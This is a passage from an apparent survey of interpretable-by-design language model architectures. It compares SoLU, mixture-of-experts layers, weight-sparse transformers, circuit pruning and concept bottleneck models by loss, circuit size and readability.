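The denominator in softmax only rescales the whole vector, and LayerNorm removes that rescaling, so the model behaves exactly as if its activation function were x × e^x. The exponential still favours large inputs over small ones, which may be why some features align with single neurons. But a researcher who looks only at activations before LayerNorm will underestimate some features that have a large effect on the output.

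Elhage and colleagues found signs that LayerNorm hides features in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples and found many more unrelated ones among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded. LayerNorm also seems to improve readability by itself. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model for readability.

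### Whether readability has to cost something

In a response to SoLU, one critic argued tentatively that making current kinds of language models more interpretable probably worsens their performance. If a network packs several concepts into each neuron because doing so lowers the loss, then giving each neuron a single meaning should raise it, if the model's size and architecture stay the same. Adding neurons would not solve the problem, because language has no obvious limit on useful concepts, and each finer distinction lowers the loss a little. Another commenter worried that if a model's loss doesn't rise, the missing concepts may have moved somewhere harder to see.

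Both SoLU results fit this argument. SoLU alone made the model weaker, and the version that avoided this performance loss probably hid some features. But the critic acknowledged that a better architecture might avoid the loss, and one that adds neurons without much extra computation could do so at a fixed training budget. Ordinary training may also leave room for improvement, as in Cammarata's image model, where changes that helped the network learn also made its last layer readable.

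A more direct way to make a model readable is to activate only a few units at a time. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) added weights that select the k most relevant units in each layer during training and switch off the rest. The model makes each prediction with and without this restriction, and training reduces the sum of the two losses. Removing the added weights after training leaves a standard transformer.

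The tests used models with about 3 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. In the best cases, the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John shrank from 79 connections to 30. In the one version tested for neuron readability, the average score for automated explanations rose from 0.41 to 0.46.

Ferrao and colleagues' method clearly reduces performance, although they describe it as not doing so. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97, depending on the version. This is a rise in loss of 0.12 to 0.20, compared with a change of about 0.01 in either direction for SoLU with LayerNorm. The restricted models also needed more computation during training, so the gap would be larger at a fixed compute budget. The smaller circuits are encouraging, but the researchers used the same pruning threshold for every model and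 did not require every circuit to perform equally well. A 30-connection circuit might be smaller partly because it does the task less well.

### Nine designs compared on chess

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, measured both loss and readability in nine small models that predict the next character in chess game records. Chess is useful because researchers know the board position after every move. For each property of the board, they found the neuron that best detected it, then averaged these neurons' scores to get "coverage". "Reconstruction" measures how well the neurons' activity reproduces the board.

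The comparison included SoLU, a gated function called GEGLU, and several mixtures of experts. Two of the mixtures were versions of Monet, which Park, Ahn and colleagues introduced in *MONET* (2025). Monet's language models have 262,144 tiny experts per layer. MoE-X is Yang and colleagues' own design. Its experts use ReLU, and its router favours experts with a low estimated number of active neurons. All nine models use the same number of parameters per token.

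| Model | Type | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Ordinary dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| ReLU | Dense | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| GEGLU | Dense, gated | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| SoLU | Dense, competing neurons | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, horizontal | Many tiny experts | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | Many tiny experts | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
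| PEER | Many tiny experts | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Switch | 8 experts, 2 active | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 8 experts, 2 active | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

GEGLU is the best example of a trade-off, with the lowest loss and the lowest coverage. But Switch and MoE-X beat the ordinary model on all three measures, while SoLU did worse on all three. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between loss and coverage is close to zero, so models with lower loss were not reliably easier or harder to interpret.

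The differences in loss are small enough that the models might rank differently in a second training run. Coverage uses the best neuron for each property, so a model with more neurons has more chances of a good match. Switch and MoE-X have four times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model, so its total training compute may not match that of the others.

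In separate experiments, larger and wider chess models had higher coverage, the opposite of what the scaling claim predicts. But these models, too, had more neurons to choose from, so the result doesn't show that a typical neuron became easier to interpret.

### Reading a gated neuron

GEGLU's low coverage is a concern because most current language models use similar gated neurons. In SwiGLU, a neuron's activity is s(x · a) × (x · c), where the first factor acts as the gate. Interpreting the neuron therefore requires knowing two patterns, a and c, and how they combine, whereas an ordinary neuron has only one pattern.

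Suppose the gate opens for legal text, and x · c is positive for plaintiffs and negative for defendants. If x · a is 3, s is about 2.9, so the neuron's activity is about 5.7 when x · c is 2 and about −5.7 when x · c is −2. The neuron adds its output vector to the stream for plaintiffs and subtracts it for defendants. A rater who saw only the passages with the highest activity would label it "plaintiffs in legal text" and miss its response to defendants.

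Activity can also be negative because the function s dips slightly below zero. When x · a is −1, s is about −0.27, so an x · c of 2 gives an activity of about −0.54, even though the text isn't legal. A reader therefore needs to check the signs of both factors as well as the sign of their product.

GEGLU's poor result may be partly due to how it was measured. If the measure counts only high positive activity as detecting a property, it will miss properties that neurons represent with negative activity. Gated neurons in real language models look more promising. Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main function comes from a gated model, and Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama, which is also gated. Gated neurons take more work to interpret, but the chess result doesn't show that they can't be interpreted.

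### Whether experts are easier to read

A mixture of experts could avoid the drawback that SoLU's critic expected, because it adds neurons but uses only some of them on each token. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that in toy models, expert layers represented features more cleanly than dense layers with comparable loss.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They chose 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of computer code, and trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the activity of between 1 and 64 neurons. If a layer's neurons are polysemantic, one neuron should do poorly and a larger group should do better. In the experts, one neuron was often nearly enough, while dense models usually needed more. The advantage was greater in models that send each token to a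 smaller fraction of their experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion.

The method favours the experts, however. Herbst and colleagues tested every expert in every layer and kept the best result, which gave the mixtures many more chances to do well. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which can unbalance the sample. If 90% of those tokens have the property, a classifier that always answers "yes" scores 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. inneratom-ai found that the router accounts for much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons in two models, which suggests a related problem.

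Herbst and colleagues also had a language model label whole experts. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and another completes the rules of role-playing games. Most labels scored above 0.8 when a second model used them to pick out passages where the labeled expert was active. Each label came from the 20 passages in which its expert contributed most strongly, so it may describe the expert's most prominent function and leave out others.

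In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied what makes the router choose an expert and reached a less tidy conclusion. For each expert, they found the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. The features fell into about 11 groups on average in both models, compared with one group for an expert with a single topic and about 17 for random features. They suggest that one expert handles unrelated topics because topics that rarely occur together interfere less, which may also explain why one neuron does. Explanations that combined several features predicted routing better than explanations based on token counts (scores of 0.49 and 0.30 in one model), but they were still far from complete.

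Specialisation may also occur in groups of neurons spread across experts, rather than in whole experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) picked out the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most on subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code. Two samples of text from the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different subjects. Each subject's neurons were spread over several experts, and those experts also served other subjects.

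Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. A router is a single matrix, so it sends tokens with similar residual streams to similar experts, and explaining its choices requires explaining the residual stream. When different models answered the same maths question, the experts they used overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. Routing is therefore hard to explain, but this doesn't contradict the evidence that individual neurons inside the experts are easier to interpret.

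The designs built for readability have mixed results on language. Monet builds each expert by combining one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves, which saves a great deal of memory. The better version of Monet, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 52.0% for an ordinary 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. With five examples in the prompt, the scores were 55.0% and 56.7%. These gaps are modest, but the evidence that Monet is readable consists largely of examples. One expert labelled "chemical compounds" responds to sulphur dioxide, but also to "Formula F1" and "Formula F2" in a passage about nutrition.

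MoE-X modeled language better than GPT-2, but it used about 50% more parameters per token. Switch, which has the same number of active parameters as MoE-X, is a fairer comparison. On one collection of web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, worse than Switch's 18.36, while the medium one had 14.78, better than Switch's 15.43. Automated explanations of the small model's neurons were about as accurate as those of autoencoder features from GPT-2, and explanations of the medium model's neurons were more accurate. These results suggest that expert layers can make a model easier to interpret with little or no increase in loss, though nobody has tested this at frontier scale.

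A model with few active units may still encode meanings in combinations of units. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a proposal for a model made of tiny experts, gives the example of two units that mean "dog" and "cat" when active separately but "bird" when active together. Training on prediction loss rewards such codes because they fit more concepts into the same units. Scores for single neurons can't rule out these codes, but researchers could look for them by checking whether units fire together more often than their separate rates would predict.

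### When understanding improves capability

Interpretability research can also help people build more capable models. One example begins with *induction heads*, which Anthropic researchers described in 2021 and 2022. These are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary", an induction head attends to the token after the first "Mary" and raises the probability of "Smith".

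At the time, other researchers were trying to replace attention with state-space models, which read text one token at a time and keep a fixed-size running summary. These models need less compute on long texts but were worse at modelling language. In "Hungry Hungry Hippos" (2022), Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used two artificial tasks to investigate why. The first, based on induction heads, gives the model a random sequence containing a special token. When that token returns, the model has to produce whatever followed it the first time. The second gives the model a list of paired symbols, then one symbol whose partner it must recall. Attention solved both tasks, but existing state-space models struggled with them.

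The team then designed a layer called H3 to supply the missing abilities. One part of the layer stores recent tokens, so it can link each token to the one before. Another part keeps these links for longer, and multiplying by the current token retrieves the relevant one. H3 solved both tasks almost perfectly and came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity on web text. A 125-million-parameter hybrid that kept two attention layers had a perplexity 1.0 point lower than the transformer's.

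In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) see a danger in such results because people can improve a model more easily when they understand it, so interpretability research may speed up AI development and increase its risks. They cite a report that induction heads were a core motivation for two capability papers, whose authors confirmed this. They worry most about AI systems that could interpret and improve themselves, and advise researchers to think carefully about what they publish.

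The argument is plausible, but the evidence that the effect is large is weak. Mckernon and Shovelain's main example is Chinchilla, whose designers fitted curves to training losses and did not need to look inside a model. Interpretability gave H3's designers a useful test, recall of paired symbols, but this was already an established test of memory in neural networks. The designers also still had to invent a layer that could pass it. SoLU came directly from interpretability research and left capability about the same. Mckernon and Shovelain also accept that some studies, such as a detailed account of how one small network does modular arithmetic, are too specific to help developers much.

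Understanding one design also doesn't guarantee that the next will be easier to interpret. Attention weights show how much a head draws on each earlier token, but H3 blends earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, so a researcher has to work out what the summary still contains.

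## Training transformers with most weights set to zero

SoLU and expert layers change how many neurons are active at once, but they leave nearly every possible connection between components in place, and those connections are a large part of what makes models hard to interpret. The tiny one-layer model that Turner and colleagues analyzed had 331 million of them, and tens of millions seemed to matter. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections themselves by training models in which most weights, the parameters that set how strongly one unit affects another, are exactly zero. They measured loss and circuit size across models of many sizes and degrees of sparsity, which gives the most direct measurement of the trade-off between capability and interpretability of any experiment.

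### Keeping only the largest weights

The models follow GPT-2's design, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries. They learn from a 35-billion-token collection of Python code that other OpenAI models wrote, part of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Each training step works as follows:

1. The optimiser adjusts every weight in the usual way, including those currently at zero.
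2. In each weight matrix, the procedure keeps the entries furthest from zero, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero.
3. The next step starts from the thinned matrix.

If an update produces the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the procedure keeps the half with the largest magnitudes, it sets 0.2 and 0.1 to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes its magnitude larger than that of a kept weight. Training begins with a dense model and lowers the share of nonzero weights over roughly the first half of the run, which works much better than starting sparse. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

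A neuron in a dense model of this width reads from and writes to all 2,048 entries of the residual stream. In the sparse models, a neuron has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). A neuron with so few connections can't read a concept that is spread over hundreds of entries, so training tends to store each concept in a few places. The models keep one dense part, a table that predicts the next token from the current one alone. The table is easy to interpret, and it lowers the loss and means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

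### Finding the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability with the 20 Python tasks described in the first section. Each task shows the model some code and tests which of two tokens it predicts next. In one task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply it is nested. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds items to them in different ways.

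For each task, a pruning procedure searches for the smallest part of the model that can still do it:

1. Every node gets an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, one entry of an attention head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream.
2. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text.
3. The procedure leaves the model's weights alone and trains the switches, minimising the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on.
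4. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

A circuit's size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes. Results depend heavily on the search's settings, so the team ran the search 256 times with different settings for every combination of model and task.

### How the model closes a string

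The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the training data, strings often open with a bracket followed by a quotation mark, and the tokeniser treats the two characters as one token. The circuit has to close the string with the same kind of mark:

1. The embedding of the opening token writes to one entry of the residual stream if the mark is double and to another if it is single.
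2. The two quotation-mark neurons from the first section, both in the first feed-forward layer, read these entries. One detects either kind of mark, and the sign of the other shows which kind it is.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key. Its query at the final token is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to whichever earlier token has a large key, which is the opening mark.
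4. The head uses the other neuron as its value, so it copies a positive or negative number to the final token. A positive number raises the logit for a double mark, and a negative one raises the logit for a single mark.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attention score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. Softmax then puts 98% of the weight on the opening mark. If the value is 1 at a double mark, −1 at a single mark and close to zero at the other tokens, the head outputs about 0.98 or −0.98, and only the sign matters for the answer.

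The two neurons and the channels of the attention head have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few edges, someone might find this circuit by following the weights, without first choosing a task and pruning the model.

The researchers tested their understanding of a more complicated circuit by predicting the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list is nested, the model detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model treats an average above 0.15 as nested. A flat list with one bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model classifies both correctly. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment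 should cause the opposite error. The researchers found both errors in the complete, unpruned model. Few circuit studies have predicted a model's mistakes on new inputs this well. The long-list error also occurred in dense models of similar capability.

The components of this circuit are much more entangled with the rest of the model. The main components have 283 edges, and those left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without the task as a guide.

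### The measured frontier

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary Python code. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance, so by this test the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The team then varied the models in several ways, and the table shows how loss and circuit size changed. The compute column assumes ordinary hardware, which doesn't skip multiplications by zero.

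| Change | Loss | Circuit size | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More zeros, same total number of weights | Rises | Shrinks | About the same |
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | Falls | Shrinks | Rises |
| More training text | Falls | Usually grows | Rises |

The top row shows a trade-off. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size leaves fewer connections, so its predictions get worse while its circuits become simpler. In the middle row, capability and interpretability both improve. The number of connections per neuron explains this apparent contradiction.

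A matrix that links 100 inputs to 100 neurons and has 1,000 nonzero weights gives each neuron ten inputs on average. Doubling both dimensions spreads the same 1,000 weights over 40,000 possible positions, so each neuron averages only five inputs and is easier to read. The larger matrix can still do everything the smaller one could, because training can leave the extra rows and columns empty. It can also express more with the same number of weights, since specifying which positions are nonzero takes about 6,700 bits, up from 4,700. Widening a model shifts the whole tradeoff curve between loss and circuit size, whereas setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size only moves it along the curve.

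Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found that width can also make up for sparsity when a model limits its active neurons instead of its weights. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.87 for automated explanations, against 0.61 in a dense model with the same loss, but the sparse model had eight times as many neurons.

At a fixed size, the design-cost claim holds for this method. The gains from width don't refute it, because a wider model takes more compute to train. The results for the scaling claim are mixed. Circuits shrank when Gao and colleagues made models more capable by widening them, but usually grew when they did so by training them longer. How a model gains its capability may therefore matter as much as how capable it is. These results cover only tasks that every model in the comparison could do, so they don't show how readable the stronger models' additional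 abilities are.

### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of comparable capability. Leo Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, and says he accepts it only because the circuits are so clean.

Training with most weights set to zero is inefficient largely because of hardware. AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply dense blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second with these units and about 60 trillion without them, so skipping the zeros gives up most of the chip's speed. Chips can take advantage of zeros that fall in a regular pattern, but the supported pattern requires only half the weights to be zero and at best doubles the speed. A specialized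 chip would need wiring to carry each weight separately to the right place, and the space this wiring takes up would limit the benefit.

Training is also inefficient because the procedure has to compute an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which ones to keep. The optimiser also stores running averages for all of them, and the run starts from a dense model. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce this overhead, but they don't expect models with mostly zero weights ever to match dense ones in efficiency.

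With a compute penalty of 100 to 1,000 times, a sparse model would be about as capable as a dense one trained on 1% to 0.1% of the same budget. For a model like Chinchilla, as estimated earlier, the loss would be about 2.2 to 2.4 instead of 1.94. These figures indicate only the scale, because the penalty comes from small models trained on Python code and may differ for other models or data. By these figures, weight sparsity has the largest measured penalty of any readable design.

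Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, hoping that larger dense models use similar circuits. If the same penalty applied, training the GPT-3-level model would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, at least 12 times as many as Google used to train PaLM. A second obstacle is that the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

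### Whether small circuits show understanding

The frontier is meaningful only if its measure of interpretability is sound. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller than a dense model's, although on a task about question marks this held for only two of the three sparse models. Drori then compared the pruned circuits with the models they came from and found several mismatches.

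One nonsensical task required the model to continue a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. No model would learn this from ordinary text, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had about ten nodes. Since pruning can find a small circuit for a skill the model doesn't have, finding one doesn't prove that the model works that way.

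Pruning also changed the function of some parts of the model. In one case, the complete model attended strongly to the name, while the pruned model spread its attention evenly and still answered correctly. In another, a node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the complete one.

Some circuits also generalised differently from the complete model. Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used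 only the second rule.

Drori points out that these results are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages may have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for "he" and "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. A reply to the post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch back on, so that a circuit can't depend on a lucky combination of missing parts.

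Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness. Their circuits did much worse on a more demanding test, which replaces each discarded node with its value from some other piece of text instead of its average. They also tried allowing each node in a circuit only two values, so that a reader would only need to know whether it is on or off. By this measure, models with more nonzero weights generally did better, the opposite of the result for circuit size. Whether having fewer nonzero weights makes a model more interpretable can therefore depend on the measure.

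Even perfectly faithful circuits for 20 tasks would cover a tiny part of what a model does. The team studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and OpenAI says large parts of the models' computation "remain uninterpreted". Testing on simple tasks may also hide some of the capability lost to sparsity. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), small models with 75% of their weights set to zero stayed accurate on a narrow family of tasks. When the researchers broadened the training data, accuracy fell at the same levels of sparsity, although this may be because the broader data was harder to learn.

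### Explaining one weight at a time

A study from July 2026 avoids choosing tasks altogether. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when a single weight matters across the whole range of training text. For each weight they sampled from the feed-forward layers, they did the following:

1. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most.
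2. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".
3. They restored the weight only where a rule applied and measured how much of the damage this undid. They then restored it only where the rule did not apply.

With a good rule, restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes most of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else undoes little. If the first undoes 90% of the damage and the second undoes 20%, the score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. A weight passed if its score was at least 0.75 and the rule applied to no more than half of all positions. To pass the robust version of the test, its average score across ten new samples of text had to be high enough to pass.

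| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed robustly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Changing the language model that wrote the rules did not eliminate the sparse models' advantage, although it shifted pass rates on the original text by up to about 30 percentage points.

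One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and most people who label neurons would accept that as a full description. The rules for its nine nonzero input weights add detail by separating one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

The gap between sparse and dense models may arise partly because effects are harder to measure in dense models. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one changes very little, and noise can hide the weight's real function. About a quarter of the sparse-model weights whose removal hurt most passed robustly, but the dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large.

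Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, because they count the zeros as trivially understood. That count is generous, since the positions of the nonzero weights carry much of the information in a sparse model, and 85% of those weights in OpenAI's model had no robust rule. Some of them may still have a clear function, because the rules test only nearby tokens and can't express an idea such as "this word refers to a person". Even when a weight has a rule, the rule identifies when the weight matters but doesn't explain what the model uses it for.

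### Cheaper ways to get sparse parts

Because sparse models are expensive to train, researchers have turned to models that already exist. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a small dense one and connected them with *bridges*, learned maps that translate activations between the two models before each attention and feed-forward layer. Training encourages accurate predictions even when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

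A researcher can then change an interpretable part of the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. Gao and colleagues gave both models a string with a double quotation mark and altered the entry in the sparse model that records the type of mark. After translation, the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat a line starting with "return" like one starting with "while", had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, and the method still requires training a sparse model. The team suggests saving compute by limiting the sparse model to a narrow but important behaviour of a frontier model, such as deception.

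*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to simplify an existing model with extra training that makes its attention patterns sparse while keeping the original loss. The feed-forward weights stay dense, but circuits for the tested tasks become orders of magnitude smaller. This is evidence that dense models contain some unnecessary complexity, at least in attention.

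In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, chosen so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on sample text. This creates a new set of units between A and B. Each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can prune the units in the same way as the nodes of a sparse model.

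Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small caused small errors to build up from layer to layer, and the loss reached 3.90. A little more training of the nonzero weights brought it down to 3.44. A model trained sparse from the start, with the same 26.8 million nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse training used 2.9 billion, about 140 times as many, though the conversion figure excludes OpenAI's original training of GPT-2. On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two methods were about equally good. On the other two, including one like the Mary and John sentences, removing the circuit from the model trained sparse did little or no harm, so pruning had missed what the model relied on.

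This is the most promising attempt so far to make weight sparsity practical, but the converted GPT-2 is much less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models. It keeps about one weight for every three in the original, compared with one in 1,000 in those models. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each new unit has a single meaning. They also applied the method to a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix.

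## Routing predictions through labelled concepts

Weight sparsity makes a model's connections easier to trace, but people still have to work out what each unit means after training. With a concept bottleneck, designers instead choose a list of meaningful concepts before training and make the model predict from them. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, has scaled a version of this idea to 8 billion parameters. As noted in the first section, Madsen and colleagues at the company reported a small loss in capability and found that the models became easier to interpret as they grew.

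### Why a fixed list loses information

Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a prediction into two steps, y = f(g(x)). In their medical example, g takes a scan and scores concepts such as "bone spurs", and f predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A doctor can see which concept scores led to the prediction. These models made about as many errors as ordinary models.

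This works when the list covers nearly everything the answer depends on, but such a list is much harder to make for language. Suppose a list includes "shopping", "gifts" and "personal names". All three fit the sentence about Mary and John, but they would fit equally well if Mary were called Kate. A model that predicted from these concepts alone could not choose the right name.

In practice, concept scores often carry information beyond the concepts themselves, a problem called leakage. Suppose a model gives "bone spurs" a score of 0.9 for patients with severe arthritis and 0.8 for patients with mild arthritis. A person would read both scores as "yes", but f can use the difference. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that such scores could support good predictions even when the concepts were unrelated to the task. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based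 Models* (2025) reports that rounding every score to yes or no stops leakage, and that training that puts little weight on concept accuracy makes it worse.

Accurate concept scores therefore don't prove that a model uses only the concepts. The usual design predicts each concept from its part of the representation. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) contrasts this with a stricter design that also predicts that part from the concept. Other designs add a second channel for information the listed concepts leave out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that information about the task can reach the prediction directly through such a channel, bypassing the concepts. Guide Labs' design has two channels of this kind.

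### A library of 33,000 concepts

No suitable list existed for general text, so Madsen and colleagues built one:

1. Mistral-Small, an open language model, read 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents. It tagged each with its subject, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. The team sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" fell together, and discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters.
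3. Mistral-Small named the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, 38% of them in science.
4. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts and labelled the whole training collection, about 11 billion passages.

Mistral-Small wrote the tags, judged the clusters, named them and rated the finished labels, so checks by people matter. Nine people rated word lists for 100 concepts, each list containing words that were unusually common in passages with that concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of ratings and were incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. Mistral-Small's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, human names 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less.

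Most names therefore fit the evidence behind them. The labels on individual passages are less reliable. Mistral-Small gave them an average of 2.94 on a five-point scale where 3 means the concept is moderately present. People who checked small samples at earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

### Dividing a prediction into three parts

The concept module sits between the last layer and the matrix that produces the logits. It takes the final vector of the residual stream, h, and divides it into three parts:

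h = k + u + r

The first part, k, comes from the labelled concepts. Each concept has a learned vector, and a small network gives each one an activity between 0 and 1. The module multiplies each vector by its activity and adds up the results. The second part, u, works in the same way but uses 101,196 "unknown" concepts, whose meanings nobody chose in advance. The residual, r, is what remains of h.

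If w is the vector for a possible next token, its logit divides in the same way:

logit = k · w + u · w + r · w

As an invented example, suppose the logit for "Mary" is 8, of which 1 comes from labelled concepts such as "personal names", 6 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual. The labelled and unknown amounts can each be broken down by individual concept. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unknown concepts for each token, so a person would have at most 160 contributions to read, plus the residual.

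The division is exact, but that doesn't make the parts meaningful. Anyone could subtract arbitrary vectors from an ordinary transformer's final vector, call the remainder a residual, and get an equally exact sum. Training has to give the parts meaning, and Madsen and colleagues use several methods to do this.

One loss trains the model to detect the labelled concepts. The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once. If the activities at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A second loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the correct labelled concepts, and a third penalises correlation between k and u. Training also randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model relies on it less.

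To limit leakage, the team replaces the model's concept activities with the correct labels during training, every time at first and then about half the time. When a smaller test model moved entirely to its own activities during its main training, its concepts matched their names much less well, but its capability did not change.

### The scaling experiment

Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, which predict text from left to right, and diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. They trained each type with and without the concept module, making four families of models. The diffusion models write in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block in any order. The transformers under the module ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters.

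The team used Hoffmann and colleagues' method to estimate the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach at each of four compute budgets. It then fitted a curve in which this loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power, called the loss exponent. The size exponent describes how quickly the best model size grows with compute. The loss floor, which comes from a separate fit, estimates the loss with unlimited parameters and text.

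| Model family | Loss exponent | Size exponent | Estimated loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 0.528 | 1.86 |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 0.621 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 0.632 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 0.686 | 1.94 |

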